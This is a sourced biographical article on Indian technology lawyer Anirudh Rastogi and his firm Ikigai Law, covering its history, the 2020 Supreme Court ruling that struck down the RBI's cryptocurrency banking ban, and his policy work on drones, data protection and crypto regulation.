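# Anirudh Rastogi: founder and managing partner of Ikigai Law

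## Education, early practice and the building of Ikigai Law

Anirudh Rastogi is an Indian technology lawyer and the founder and managing partner of Ikigai Law, a firm with offices in New Delhi and Bengaluru. The firm advises technology companies and their investors on contracts, regulation, fundraising and disputes. It also has a technology-policy practice, which helps clients follow, respond to and influence proposed rules on technology. Rastogi is best known for his cryptocurrency work. In 2020 his firm represented exchanges in the Supreme Court case that ended a central-bank ban on banking services for the industry. Much of the published information about him comes from the firm or from short speaker biographies, so the source of each claim matters.

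### What a technology-policy practice does

Indian ministries write much of the law that technology companies must follow, as rules issued under an Act of Parliament. Since 2014, a government-wide policy has set out how ministries should consult the public before a bill goes to the Cabinet, and it is also meant to guide rule-making. The Department of Telecommunications' *Policy on pre-legislative consultation* (2014) reproduces the policy in full.

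The ministry publishes its draft with a note explaining the key provisions in simple language, or at least a summary of the reasons for the law, its main elements, its cost and its likely effect on the environment, fundamental rights and livelihoods. The material stays public for at least thirty days, and the ministry then puts a summary of the comments on its website. It may also meet interested parties, but it decides who takes part and how. The law ministry then vets the bill and checks that the consultation happened.

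Practice is much looser. When the policy came out, a writer on the legal blog Law and Other Things, in *New Policy on Pre-Legislative Scrutiny of Bills*, doubted that a court would enforce it, because it was only an executive policy. The Hindu reported that by the winter session of 2021 the government had introduced 227 of 301 bills without prior consultation, and that at least 40 of the other 74 had not had their full thirty days. Those figures don't cover rules. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), which leads on data protection and AI, did put its draft data protection rules out for comment in 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology opened consultation* gives the closing date as 5 March.

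A law firm can take part in this process before a draft exists, during the comment period, or in the surrounding meetings. The firm's own profile in the Chambers legal directory, *Ikigai Law* (2025), describes the work as tracking developments, assessing how they would affect a client's business, settling the client's position and presenting it to officials. The firm responds to published proposals, and also uses articles and outreach earlier to try to shape what the ministry proposes. It also advises industry associations, helping them find a position that members with different interests can all accept.

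The gaps in the consultation policy probably make such a practice more valuable. If a ministry can skip the comment period or choose whom it meets, a company that hears of a draft early has an advantage over one that waits for it to appear online. Rastogi described public policy as "one part law and two part communication" in Ikigai Law's press release *TRA Managing Partner Rastogi Rebrands Tech Law and Policy Practice to 'Ikigai'* (2018). He had earlier told the business magazine site BW Disrupt, in *'Do What You Love & Give It Your All'*, that entrepreneurs are often happier with more rules that are clear than with fewer that are ambiguous.

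Ikigai Law also claims to be the first law firm with a policy practice devoted exclusively to technology and innovation. The claim appears in its Chambers profile and, in similar terms, in its listing on Law.asia, a legal news and directory site. The firm supplied both texts, and neither directory confirms the claim in its own commentary.

### Education and first jobs

Rastogi graduated from the National Law Institute University (NLIU) in Bhopal in 2006. He spent two years at the Indian firm Nishith Desai Associates, then joined the Singapore office of the American firm O'Melveny & Myers in 2008 and stayed there until he returned to India in 2012. This chronology comes from the Indian legal news site Legally India, which has the fullest independent account of his early career.

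The One Take Show, a podcast on which Rastogi was a guest, introduced him as an alumnus of Harvard Law School who is qualified to practise in India and New York. His firm has called him a Harvard alumnus since at least 2018. No source gives his Harvard degree, the dates he studied there or the date of his admission in New York. Legally India's account of his career shows no obvious gap between jobs for a year of study, which doesn't make the claim doubtful but leaves the year uncertain.

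In 2014, two years into running his own practice, Rastogi published a textbook on cyber law with LexisNexis. According to a bookseller's page, Deccan Law House's *Cyber Law-Law of Information Technology and Internet*, the book covers the Information Technology Act, the main Indian statute on the subject, as well as jurisdiction, cybercrime, online intellectual property, electronic contracts and electronic evidence. It also covers intermediary liability, meaning the responsibility of platforms for what their users post. Other sections deal with state surveillance, cloud computing, social media regulation and virtual currencies, which were less settled topics at the time.

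Virtual currencies are the notable topic in the bookseller's description, because Rastogi was treating them as part of Indian technology law four years before his firm went to the Supreme Court over them. The Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the central bank, did not bar the institutions it regulates from serving anyone dealing in virtual currencies until its circular of 6 April 2018. The description does not give Rastogi's view of them, so it is evidence only of early interest.

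Rastogi has also taught. The One Take Show described him as visiting faculty at National Law University, Delhi, and the Indian Institute of Management in Indore. According to a later biography on the website of the Observer Research Foundation, a think tank, he formerly held the Indore post and also mentored sustainable-fashion startups for a time.

### TRA Law and the change of 2018

Rastogi founded TRA Law in Delhi in 2012 with Jitender Tanikella. The two had graduated from NLIU in the same year and both started at Nishith Desai Associates, though Tanikella left after a year for another Indian firm, Luthra & Luthra. Tanikella specialised in corporate work, investments and regulatory structuring, and Rastogi in startups and technology law.

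TRA Law still took on work outside technology. BW Disrupt described it as a general practice for "new-age businesses". Its tagline was "lawyers for innovation", which Rastogi interpreted broadly enough to include the Partition Museum as well as the online-education company Udacity. Another client, TeamIndus, was a private Indian venture that planned to land a craft on the Moon. Rastogi advised on its launch contract with the Indian Space Research Organisation. The mission never flew, and the firm's Law.asia listing now marks it as abandoned.

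A lawyer who joined in those years told SCC Online, a legal publisher's site, that the firm grew from three or four fee-earners to more than fifteen in a little over four years. The lawyer, who had since moved to Trilegal, a much bigger firm, said TRA Law's clients were companies just starting out, while Trilegal's brought problems that young companies could only dream of having. Working with startups gives a small firm a niche, but those that succeed may take their larger deals elsewhere.

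In September 2018 Tanikella told Legally India that he and Rastogi were dissolving their partnership, TRA Law, as they contemplated "separate practices and new endeavours", and he set up on his own. Rastogi called the change "simply a rebranding exercise". Both descriptions are accurate. TRA Law legally ended because a two-person partnership cannot continue after one partner leaves, and a sole proprietorship, a business owned by one person, replaced it. But Rastogi kept a practice of 13 fee-earners and renamed it Ikigai Law, after a Japanese term he explained as a "reason for being". In a press release on 28 September, the firm put the team at 14 lawyers.

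This history explains why sources disagree about when Ikigai Law began. Law.asia gives 2012, the year the practice opened under its old name. The press release dates Rastogi's launch of the firm to 2018, when the name and the proprietorship were new. A 2017 start matches neither event, and may come from lawyers' career histories that apply the new name retroactively. For example, Nehaa Chaudhari's career history in Legal60's *Ikigai Law to become equity partnership, promotes Nehaa Chaudhari, Aparajita Srivastava* places her at "Ikigai Law" from November 2017, ten months before anything of that name existed. In short, Rastogi co-founded the practice in 2012 and has run it as Ikigai Law since 2018.

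### Partners, size and clients

The proprietorship lasted less than two years. Around June 2020, Rastogi turned the firm back into a partnership and brought in Chaudhari as its second equity partner. He told Legally India, whose report Legal60 carries, that they were finishing a "lockstep" structure, in which partners' profit shares rise with seniority regardless of how much business they bring in. Aparajita Srivastava became a salaried partner, without equity. The firm then had three partners and 20 fee-earners.

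The two women had different backgrounds, and the firm's practices are still divided along the same lines. Chaudhari graduated from the NALSAR University of Law in Hyderabad in 2013 and spent more than three years at the Centre for Internet and Society, an Indian research organisation. She then took a master's degree at Harvard Law School, where she worked at its internet research centre, before joining TRA Law to lead public policy. Her background was in research and advocacy, and she had hardly worked in law firms. Srivastava had worked at several law firms, then in-house at the payments company PayU and the messaging company Hike, before joining in March 2019 to lead regulatory work. She now heads the product and fintech practice, according to Chambers.

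Ikigai Law says it often starts work on a product while the client still has only an idea. The lawyers ask whether the product is legal at its core and, if it isn't, look for a redesign that complies with the law and is still worth selling. Before launch, they review the screens customers will see and write the contracts. The best-documented example is FamPay, a payments app for teenagers. The firm advised it on a payment card with no number printed on it, and Chambers records that the firm later helped it obtain a regulatory approval from the RBI. A FamPay employee told Law.asia that the firm gave steady support on contracts with "parties that are far bigger in size than we are".

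Later headcounts come from the firm. The undated Law.asia listing, which mentions a deal from 2021, gives 36 professionals, four of them partners. The 2025 Chambers profile gives five partners and more than 40 lawyers. The practice has roughly tripled in size since the split with Tanikella, although counts of fee-earners, professionals and lawyers are not quite comparable.

Both entries also list the second office, in Bengaluru. Chaudhari now works there, according to the current commentary in *Ikigai Law* from Legal 500, another legal directory, although Chambers still places her in New Delhi. Legal 500 also names lawyers below the three established partners. Sreenidhi Srinivasan leads the data practice, Aman Taneja handles online content and advertising, and Rutuja Pol handles government affairs and policy. Rastogi once told BW Disrupt that a founder's key job is to hire and keep the right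 people and that "everything else can be delegated". The range of named specialists suggests that he has delegated a fair amount.

The firm's clients have changed along with its staff. In *Ikigai Law* (2018), the business site siliconindia named mostly young Indian companies, including the food-delivery service Swiggy, the clothing-rental company Flyrobe and the cryptocurrency exchange Koinex. The 2025 Chambers profile lists Microsoft, Panasonic and the brewer AB InBev, as well as public bodies such as UNESCO, the British High Commission, the government of Tamil Nadu and MeitY. Legal 500 also lists a grant from Australia's foreign ministry, which the firm holds jointly with NALSAR and a University of Melbourne centre, for a project on inclusive AI in health technology. The firm's company clients are among those who respond to MeitY's draft rules. Policy specialists often advise both sides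 of a consultation, but the Chambers profile does not explain how the firm keeps the two kinds of work apart.

Some of the firm's claims about its clients have become broader over time, and the narrower wording is safer. The 2018 press release described Koinex as India's first *multi-crypto* exchange, meaning one that dealt in several currencies. The One Take Show referred to "one of India's first cryptocurrency exchanges". The later Law.asia listing and the 2025 profile credited the firm with helping to launch India's first crypto exchange.

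The firm finds work partly through publishing. Rastogi told BW Disrupt that he was investing in training and "thought leadership", and the firm's blog has more than 350 articles, according to the Law.asia listing. The firm also publishes a technology-policy newsletter. *TechTicker Edition 74* (Menon, 2026), published in February 2026, covers India's AI summit instead of the usual monthly round-up.

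### Contracts that people can read

Rastogi also argues that businesses should write contracts that the people signing them can understand, with pictures where they help. He gave a TEDx talk on the subject, "Reimagining Contracts to Empower Millions", according to the Integrative Lawyers of the World podcast page *Anirudh Rastogi, India*.

His argument for readable contracts is as much commercial as ethical. At a panel the firm wrote up in *How Do You Exhibit A Legal Contract In An Art Gallery?* (2021), he said that a readable contract can narrow a "trust deficit" between a company and its customers. Another speaker, Camilla Anderson, gave the example of a clause, found in many standard contracts, that lets one party change the terms alone. Lawyers tend to leave it deep in the text, but she would put it at the front, in bold and in colour, so that it surprises nobody later.

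The firm has tried the approach with at least two clients. One was a consumer startup with a complicated new product that buyers knew nothing about. According to siliconindia, the simpler contract made the product easier and faster to sell, though its promotional profile doesn't include the company's name or any sales figures. The firm also drew up illustrated contracts for gig workers at Swiggy. Delivery workers are in a weaker position than customers choosing a product, so a contract that helps them understand their terms is clearly useful, even though it doesn't improve those terms.

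### Rankings and awards

Legal directories are the main outside assessment of Rastogi's standing. Chambers' Asia-Pacific *Ranking tables* (2026) put Ikigai Law in Band 2 for technology and telecommunications in India. Only Trilegal ranks higher, and much larger firms such as Khaitan & Co and AZB & Partners are a band below. Rastogi has appeared in the individual rankings for seven years and Chaudhari for five. The directory's review places him in Band 2 and her in Band 3. Chambers' *Ikigai Law* (2026), from that year's FinTech Guide, places the firm in Band 2, Rastogi in Band 1 and Srivastava in Band 3 for financial technology.

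An earlier Chambers listing ranked Rastogi in Band 3 and Chaudhari in Band 5. Their apparently quick rise since then may partly reflect changes in the table. The earlier category covered technology, media and telecoms, while the current one excludes media. Every firm in the 2026 table also shows exactly two years of ranking, which suggests that Chambers restarted the count in 2025.

Legal 500's current commentary on the firm is favourable but gives no tier or guide year. An older Legal 500 profile, also titled *Ikigai Law*, ranked the firm in Tier 1 for data protection, Tier 2 for financial regulation and technology, and Tier 3 for aviation. That profile is also undated but refers to events of 2020, so its tiers show only past rankings.

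Chambers calls its rankings "editorial judgments informed by evidence". It explains in *How law firm rankings are decided* (2026) that a firm submits its own account of the past year's work, free of charge, and nominates referees. Researchers interview some of them and weigh their answers against what competitors and others in the market say. Chambers states in its *Methodology* that a submission does not guarantee a place. Legal 500, in *How it works*, describes a similar mix of submissions, client references and peer opinion, with no single formula.

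So a high band is decent evidence that clients are satisfied and that rivals take the firm seriously, but weak evidence of results, because nobody in the process checks whether the advice was right or whether a ministry changed a rule because of it. The client who praised the firm's "unparalleled involvement in public policy" to Legal 500 had paid for the firm's work and was describing its activity rather than its results. The written commentary can also be out of date. In its 2026 table, Chambers still credits another firm, Cyril Amarchand Mangaldas, with expertise in a 2019 data protection bill that the government withdrew in 2022.

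According to ORF, the recruiter Idex Legal named Rastogi managing partner of the year in 2020, and the magazine Asian Legal Business placed him among Asia's 50 leading technology, media and telecoms lawyers in 2024. ORF dates his "Achiever of the Year" award from BusinessWorld magazine to 2019, while the One Take Show gives 2017. The earlier year is almost certainly right, because Ikigai Law cited it as a 2017 award in a September 2018 press release. BW Disrupt, a sister title of BusinessWorld, called Rastogi a contender for its 2017 list of 40 entrepreneurs under 40.

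## The Supreme Court challenge to the cryptocurrency banking ban

### What the RBI ordered

Rastogi's best-known case began with a four-paragraph Reserve Bank of India circular, *Prohibition on dealing in Virtual Currencies (VCs)* (2018). On 6 April the RBI told the banks, finance companies and payment providers it regulates to stop dealing in virtual currencies immediately, and to stop providing services to anyone who dealt in them. Those services included keeping accounts, lending against virtual tokens and transferring money for purchases or sales. Institutions that already had such customers got three months to drop them. The RBI gave "associated risks" as its reason and referred to three public warnings it had issued since 2013.

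Virtual currencies stayed legal, and people could still hold them, swap one for another, or pay with them where a seller agreed. But an exchange needs to move rupees, because customers deposit them to buy and withdraw them when they sell, and the exchange takes its commission in rupees. The Supreme Court accepted in *Internet and Mobile Association of India v. Reserve Bank of India* (2020), a judgment by Justice V. Ramasubramanian, that exchanges had found no way to survive without banks.

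Some exchanges tried peer-to-peer trading, in which the buyer pays directly into the seller's bank account and the exchange only holds the virtual currency until the payment arrives. The exchanges' lawyer told the court that only one exchange, CoinDCX, was surviving this way.

Koinex, which Rastogi's team had helped set up, was less than a year old when it and other exchanges lost their banks. Its co-founder Rahul Raj wrote in *Koinex shutdown announcement* (Raj, 2019) that trading began on 25 August 2017. According to company figures in Crowdfund Insider's *Citing Regulatory Duress, Another Indian Crypto Platform, Koinex, Shuts Down*, it became India's largest exchange within four months and added more than 40,000 users in 24 hours at its peak that December. Ikigai Law's later claim to have helped launch India's first crypto exchange looks doubtful, because the authorities had raided two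 Bitcoin trading firms in Ahmedabad in 2013.

### Going straight to the Supreme Court

The fullest account of the strategy comes from the winning side, in BW Legal World's 2020 *Interview With Anirudh Rastogi And Tanya Sadana Of Ikigai Law*. Sadana, who had led the litigation for the firm, said that the circular caused panic and that the industry disagreed about how to respond. Some companies went to various High Courts. Several exchanges that were already clients approached the firm, which advised them to bring in individual traders and the exchanges' promoters, the Indian term for a company's founders and controlling owners.

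The firm wanted individual citizens among the petitioners because Article 19(1)(g) of the Constitution protects the freedom to carry on a trade or business only for citizens, and a company is not a citizen. The firm expected the RBI to raise this point. Recruiting individuals took some persuasion, because not everyone was comfortable challenging the central bank.

Sadana said the firm filed within ten days of the circular. Ikigai Law's *Breaking Down The Indian Supreme Court's Crypto-Writ Verdict* (2020) gives the filing date as 17 April 2018, eleven days after the circular. Either way, the firm filed quickly, even though the petitioners were scattered across the country.

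The Constitution lets people petition the Supreme Court directly to enforce a fundamental right, but the court can send them to a High Court first. Rastogi said a few senior counsel had warned him that the Supreme Court would not take this case directly. The firm filed there anyway, arguing that cutting a whole industry off from banking was a matter of national importance. On 17 May 2018 the court barred the High Courts from hearing any petition against the circular.

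Rastogi called the decision "a bold move for the time", but it was probably less of a gamble than that suggests, because the Supreme Court already had the subject before it. Two petitions asking for virtual currencies to be banned or regulated had been pending since November 2017, and on 1 May the judges attached the exchanges' petition to them.

The case then slowed down. In October 2018 the judges adjourned it to wait for a government committee's report. The following February, the committee recommended a total ban on private cryptocurrencies and endorsed the RBI's actions. The bench changed a couple of times, and Rastogi said the lawyers had to start again with each new set of judges. They wrote tens of drafts of a one-page explainer on how the technology works.

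In August 2019, after lengthy argument, the court found that the RBI had not adequately answered the petitioners and ordered it to reply to each point. Koinex's parent company, Discidium Internet Labs, had suggested safeguards that might make a banking ban unnecessary, including insurance for customers' assets, minimum capital for exchanges, a self-regulatory organisation (an industry body that sets and enforces rules for its members) and a dashboard for government agencies to monitor trading. The RBI rejected them all, arguing, for instance, that minimum capital would not address anonymous transactions and that insurers were outside its jurisdiction.

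### Two petitions and two legal teams

Sadana ran the case for Ikigai Law. Avinash Menon, a lawyer from outside the firm, filed the petition as advocate-on-record, the kind of lawyer entitled to file in the Supreme Court. Nakul Dewan, a senior advocate also from outside the firm, argued the case. The petitioners included the exchanges Koinex and Coindelta, along with founders, shareholders and traders.

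The Internet and Mobile Association of India (IAMAI), an industry body, filed a separate petition a few weeks later. Nishith Desai Associates' *Landmark Supreme Court judgment paves way for virtual currencies in india* (2020) confirms that the firm, where Rastogi had started his career, represented IAMAI and briefed the advocate Ashim Sood, who argued its case.

The two petitions are easy to confuse because the court decided them together under IAMAI's name, although the exchanges had filed first. Ramasubramanian calls IAMAI's petition the first in one passage of the judgment and the second in another. The winners' publicity adds to the confusion, since the Nishith Desai announcement mentions only IAMAI, while BW Legal World opened its interview by congratulating Rastogi, Sadana and their firm on "winning" the case. Bar & Bench's *Positive step towards freedom of trade, but banks will remain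 cautious* is a better guide because it describes both petitions and identifies both sets of lawyers.

Rastogi shares the credit with others. He headed the firm behind one of the two petitions and took part in the decision to go directly to the Supreme Court, but he didn't argue the case or lead it day to day. Sood was the only lawyer Ramasubramanian thanked by name at the end of his judgment, for the "skillful manner" in which Sood "led the attack" on the circular.

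The RBI objected, as the firm had expected, that the petitioners were not citizens. Ramasubramanian wrote that the objection might hold against IAMAI, an association of companies, but not against the exchanges, because their shareholders and promoters had joined their petition. He then decided the whole case on the freedom of trade. The ruling is the best independent evidence that the strategy Sadana described made a difference. It doesn't prove that the challenge would otherwise have failed, since IAMAI might have found individuals of its own.

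### The judgment of 4 March 2020

Ikigai Law's breakdown of the ruling covers about a dozen of the petitioners' arguments, only one of which the court accepted.

Their most ambitious argument was that the RBI had no power over virtual currencies, because these are goods and the banking statutes deal with money. Dewan relied on four traditional characteristics of money: it is a medium of exchange, a unit of account and a store of value, and it finally discharges a debt. Virtual currencies were not legal tender and few people accepted them, so he argued that they did not qualify as money.

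Foreign courts had variously called virtual currencies property, commodities, funds and a means of payment, and Ramasubramanian compared the courts to the blind men who each describe one part of an elephant. He concluded that the RBI can deal with anything that can act as money in certain circumstances, and that it may act before any damage occurs. The court rejected the petitioners' argument that the RBI could regulate but not prohibit, because a power to regulate can include a power to prohibit, and the circular had not banned trading in any case.

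That left the freedom of trade, which the state may restrict only within reason. The court used a four-part test of proportionality:

1. The measure must have a proper purpose.
2. It must have a rational connection to that purpose.
3. There must be no less invasive alternative.
4. The importance of the aim must bear a proper relation to the importance of the right.

Because a business without a bank account more or less has to close, the RBI carried a heavy burden of justification.

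The court rejected the hobbyists' claim because the Constitution protects occupations and businesses, not pastimes. People who traded for a living could claim that protection but still had other ways to trade, whereas the banking ban had dealt the exchanges a "deadly blow".

The RBI lost mainly because it had no evidence of harm. It had never claimed that any bank or other institution it supervised had lost money or otherwise suffered by serving an exchange. Ramasubramanian said it needed to show "at least some semblance of any damage", and it had shown none. The government's indecision also counted against the circular. The RBI kept insisting that it had not banned virtual currencies, while official committees had drafted two bills, one allowing virtual currencies to be sold on recognised exchanges and the other banning them altogether.

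The RBI's power to act preventively is in tension with the requirement that it first show damage. Ramasubramanian answered that having a power is different from the manner and extent of its use, but this leaves a regulator to guess how much evidence it needs to intervene early. The RBI had pointed to other harm, including a fraud called GainBitcoin that it put at 20 billion rupees, but the victims of that fraud were investors, and the court was looking for harm to banks.

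Three exchanges in IAMAI together had about 1.7 million verified users and held some 13.65 billion rupees of customers' money. The petitioners saw this as evidence of what the circular had put at risk. Ramasubramanian took it as a reason not to overturn the RBI lightly, since a central bank might see a parallel economy growing.

The winning lawyers have described the ruling a little too broadly. Dewan and Naik wrote in *Let's Trade Crypto* that the court had held that other forms of regulation could have achieved the RBI's objectives, and Ikigai Law read it in much the same way. Ramasubramanian found that the RBI had not considered alternatives before it issued the circular, and he cited the government committee's early view that regulation could be enough. But he declined to examine whether the RBI's later objections to Discidium's safeguards were sound, so the ruling rests more on the lack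 of evidence of harm than on the availability of alternatives.

The victory was narrow because the court set aside the circular but left the RBI's power intact, so a new order with proper evidence behind it might survive. Rastogi seems to have understood this. He told BW Legal World that the RBI or the government might push for "a nuanced law that addresses the court's concerns".

### What happened to Koinex and the banks

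The ruling came too late for Koinex, which had closed more than eight months earlier, on 27 June 2019. Raj blamed the shutdown on the closure of the bank accounts that held users' deposits, according to The Block's *Another top Indian crypto exchange, Koinex, is shutting down amidst regulatory uncertainty*. Koinex also complained that the government had given no clear direction while the case was pending, according to CoinDesk's *Another Indian Crypto Exchange Shuts Down Blaming Banking Ban* (2019). Coindelta, Coinome and Zebpay had shut down before Koinex.

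Discidium, the company behind Koinex, had about 120.5 million rupees at the Central Bank of India, a commercial bank. When Discidium asked to close the account in May 2018, the bank referred the request to higher authorities and kept the money. The RBI told the court that it had never ordered a freeze, but argued that releasing the funds was outside the main case. The judges called this response "lukewarm" and ordered the RBI to have the bank release the money with interest.

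Rastogi predicted in 2020 that banks would stay cautious about the rest of the industry, because the regulator was still uncomfortable with the business and the rules were uncertain. He was right, though Bar & Bench found that other lawyers expected the same.

More than a year after the judgment, HDFC Bank and SBI Cards were among the institutions still citing the invalidated 2018 circular to warn customers against virtual currencies, BOOM reported. Lenders had begun withdrawing services from crypto businesses before some of those warnings went out, according to BloombergQuint's *RBI Guides Banks On Due Diligence For Crypto Dealings Of Customers*. On 31 May 2021, the RBI told banks in *Customer Due Diligence for transactions in Virtual Currencies (VC)* (Reserve Bank of India, 2021) that they could no longer cite the circular. They could continue checking customers under the rules on identity,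 money laundering and foreign exchange, which still gave cautious banks reasons to resist crypto dealings.

The next year the American exchange Coinbase switched off payments in India through UPI, the country's instant bank-transfer system. Its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, blamed informal pressure from the RBI, Business Standard reported. Another exchange, CoinSwitch Kuber, then disabled rupee deposits through both UPI and bank transfer, according to Forkast, which also quoted an accountant who attributed the reluctance to the RBI's worries about money-laundering controls. Armstrong was speaking for a company with a grievance, but his account closely fits Rastogi's explanation that the regulator's discomfort was enough to keep payment services away without a formal ban.

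By December 2025 the RBI had moved its 2021 notice to its list of *Withdrawn circulars*, without giving a reason there. The withdrawal doesn't revive the 2018 ban, which the court had set aside.

The RBI still opposes the industry. In July 2026 it told a parliamentary panel that India should not legalise virtual assets at this stage, according to unnamed sources in Deccan Chronicle's *RBI Warns Parliament Panel on Crypto as Economic Threat* (2026). India still had no formal framework for them, Free Press Journal noted in *RBI Reiterates Crypto Policy Should Lean Towards Prohibition, Flags Tax Risks*. In September the finance ministry opposed regulating cryptocurrency and favoured promoting the RBI's own digital currency, Hindustan Times reported in *Centre opposes cryptocurrency regulation over investor risks* (2026). More than six years after the judgment, India had not passed the nuanced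 law that Rastogi thought might follow it.

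## Policy work and public views on regulating new technology

Rastogi's most consistent public view is that technology companies can accept a lot of regulation as long as it is clear. When his firm was still called TRA Law, he told BW Disrupt that businesses needed only "enabling regulations, implemented with clarity" from the government, and that any other incentive was a bonus. He gave the example of the cryptocurrency industry, which he said "would rather be licenced than live under uncertainty".

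He was speaking as an adviser to that industry, and a company facing a possible ban has obvious reasons to prefer a licence. His view also doesn't settle how strict the clear rules should be or who should write them. On those questions, he and his firm have mostly sided with the businesses they advise.

### Drones

In October 2014 India's aviation regulator, the Directorate General of Civil Aviation, banned non-government drone flights until it issued regulations. The notice did not say who would enforce the ban. Shashank Srinivasan, a drone pilot and conservation consultant, described the effects in a 2018 article for CASI, the University of Pennsylvania's centre for the study of India. People kept hiring operators to map farms and film events, with drones bought on grey markets or brought in by relatives in their luggage. Companies trying to build a proper business suffered more, because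 investors avoided products that might be illegal. These effects of four years of ambiguity fit Rastogi's argument well.

The regulator issued its first rules in August 2018, and they took effect on 1 December. Operators could now fly drones if they applied through an online platform, Digital Sky, and got permission from specified government agencies. The platform would also give or refuse final clearance just before take-off. Operators had to insure themselves against injury or damage to third parties, according to Khaitan & Co's *Flying Drones in India Legal from 1 December 2018!*. The rules still prohibited flying a drone beyond the operator's sight or releasing a load in mid-air, which ruled out deliveries.

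In a September 2018 press release, Ikigai Law claimed some of the credit for the rules, mentioning "Rastogi's role in the finalisation" of them and attributing the word "pioneering" to the Economic Times. The wording is ambiguous, and the newspaper may have been praising the rules rather than Rastogi. The One Take Show later said in its introduction of Rastogi that the Economic Times had named him a "pioneer" in pushing the regulations through. Neither source gives the article's headline, date or author, and the article is hard to trace, so the praise is best treated as the firm's own account of what the newspaper said.

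The firm also did not explain what his role was. Srinivasan wrote that the rules came out of two public consultations and an unknown number of private meetings, so a lawyer could have contributed a good deal without leaving a public record. A seat on the government's drone task force would be firmer evidence that he contributed. NDTV's *Government Forms Panels To Help Drone Technology Task Force* (2018) reported that the 13-member task force, under the junior aviation minister Jayant Sinha, had created three committees, including one on policy and law. NDTV named only the minister and senior officials, and there is no apparent record that Rastogi sat on the task force or its committees.

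Nishith Desai Associates is more specific, saying it was a "special invitee" on the task force and worked closely on drafting the policy roadmap that the aviation ministry released in January 2019. This claim is also self-reported, but someone could check it against the task force's records.

Ikigai Law's later claims are mostly about its work for clients. According to its Law.asia listing, the firm advised the Drone Federation of India, an industry body, and the wider industry on dealing with regulators over six years of policy changes. In its Chambers (2025) profile, the firm says it has also advised the government on drones policy and helped India's largest drone manufacturer challenge the award of the government's largest drone procurement tender. The firm gives no dates for its government work, so it is impossible to tell whether that work overlapped with its work for the industry or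 the tender challenge.

The ministry issued a new version of the rules in March 2021, which the industry criticised as too restrictive, and overhauled it that August. Nishith Desai Associates' *Drone regime in India significantly liberalised* (2021) highlighted simpler registration and the admission of foreign companies. Ikigai Law's *The Drone Rules As A Model Approach To Emerging Technology Regulation* (2022), an unsigned post, goes into more detail:

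- The smallest drones, which cannot fly far or carry much, escaped almost all the requirements.
- Officials got deadlines for processing registrations.
- The ministry dropped most of the compulsory safety hardware and software that the industry had called impractical, while keeping the option of requiring some of it later.

The firm thought other regulators should copy the approach, expect to revise their rules often, delegate work they lack the staff for and listen to industry. It praised the ministry for accepting the industry's feedback but did not say whether any of that feedback came from the firm or its clients. Srinivasan had drawn a different lesson from the 2018 rules, that startups and corporations could manage the permits and fees far more easily than farming communities or charities. He wanted civil society groups to help write the next version. The lighter 2021 rules probably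 helped small users as well, but the ministry's quick response to industry does not show that it heard from anyone else.

In September 2025 the ministry published a draft drone bill that would replace the 2021 rules. *Grounding Drones* (Saxena, 2025) reported that industry bodies worried the bill could reverse the sector's recent progress. Ikigai Law's submission on the bill (2025) is the best published example of its drone policy work. The firm objected that section 45 left nearly every practical question, from training to traffic management, to rules that did not yet exist, and it asked the ministry to publish drafts of those rules alongside the bill. It also opposed prison sentences and warned that officials could ground a drone carrying medical supplies on mere suspicion. Finally, it wanted the bill to restore the 2021 exemptions for small drones and research prototypes, which the draft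 had dropped.

The submission also proposed a regulatory sandbox, a supervised scheme in which companies test new products under relaxed rules. Operators would start with trial flights beyond their line of sight and progress to commercial ones as they gathered safety data. The firm was still asking for a legal route to such flights seven years after the first rules prohibited them.

### Data protection

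The draft Personal Data Protection Bill of 2018 affected almost all of Ikigai Law's clients. The firm said in a September 2018 press release that its policy practice was playing "an important role in consolidating industry opinion" for submission to the government. There is independent evidence of at least one meeting, an invitation-only roundtable on 7 September where Rastogi and Chaudhari discussed the bill with founders. The firm held it with Inc42, a news site for startups.

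In his reported remarks, Rastogi explained the law. He told the founders that personal data covers more than names and addresses. If a cab company knows that someone travels to the same coffee shop every day, that pattern could be enough to identify the person. He also advised product teams to work closely with lawyers on consent screens, so that good data practices did not ruin the user experience.

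The founders made most of the objections. The bill would have required companies to keep at least one copy of personal data in India and to store "critical" data only there, although the government had not yet defined that category. Founders said that Indian servers cost more than those in the United States or Singapore and lacked some cloud services. They also expected to lose customers when they asked existing users for fresh consent, and thought that penalties of up to 150 million rupees could seriously damage a startup. Inc42 did not attribute any of these complaints to Rastogi, who gathered the industry's opinions but may not have shared them all.

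The firm does not appear to have published a submission on the 2018 bill or on MeitY's 2025 draft rules. It says in its Chambers profile that it has written long reports for industry bodies on encryption and cross-border data flows. The government passed a different law, the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, in 2023 and issued the final rules under it in 2025. Ikigai Law's *A Closer Look At The DPDP Rules, 2025*, a guide for businesses rather than a policy argument, welcomed the "much-needed clarity" of the final text.

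Chaudhari, another partner at the firm, commented on the draft rules in Outlook India's *Explained*. She said that overly prescriptive language stops companies from making their own decisions about risk, and asked for some flexibility. Her request partly conflicts with Rastogi's preference for more rules that are clear, because a flexible rule is often less certain. In the same article, Apar Gupta, a lawyer who founded the Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group, made a nearly opposite complaint. He thought the government had kept the Act's principles vague so that it could fill in the details later without much constraint. Ikigai Law made much the same objection to the drone bill that autumn. Businesses and civil liberties groups can evidently agree that a law leaves too much to officials, even if they want different things written into it.

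### A law for cryptocurrency

Rastogi's most detailed proposals date from late 2021, when the government was preparing a cryptocurrency bill. The finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, had said Bitcoin would not become a currency but had not said whether people could still trade it. Rastogi discussed the bill in a webinar with Aritra Sarkhel, head of public policy at the exchange WazirX, and Business Insider reported his views in *The lawyer behind getting India’s 2018 crypto ban quashed hasn’t ruled out*. The article wrongly describes him as IAMAI's lawyer in the Supreme Court case.

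Rastogi thought lawmakers would struggle to keep up with such a fast-moving technology, so he wanted the bill to lay down broad principles without micromanaging. Streaming and online shopping companies had regulated themselves for a couple of years, and he thought crypto companies deserved the same chance. He proposed that the government create a self-regulatory organisation to write guidelines on two or three issues, including investor protection and advertising. If the government insisted on tougher provisions, he wanted the strictest ones to have sunset clauses, so that they would expire on a set date and lawmakers would have to reconsider them.

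He also wanted cryptocurrency businesses to have room to experiment. He called it "bizarre" that the RBI's existing sandbox excluded them, because sandboxes are meant for poorly understood products with regulatory problems. He was not surprised that the government refused to recognise Bitcoin as a currency, but he asked for exceptions to any ban on crypto payments. One was for "gas fees", the charges that developers pay in cryptocurrency to run transactions on a blockchain, since Indian developers could hardly build on these networks without paying them. Another was for licensed cross-border money transfers, which he said cryptocurrency could make much cheaper and faster. He thought the dispute might return to the Supreme Court if the law was too restrictive.

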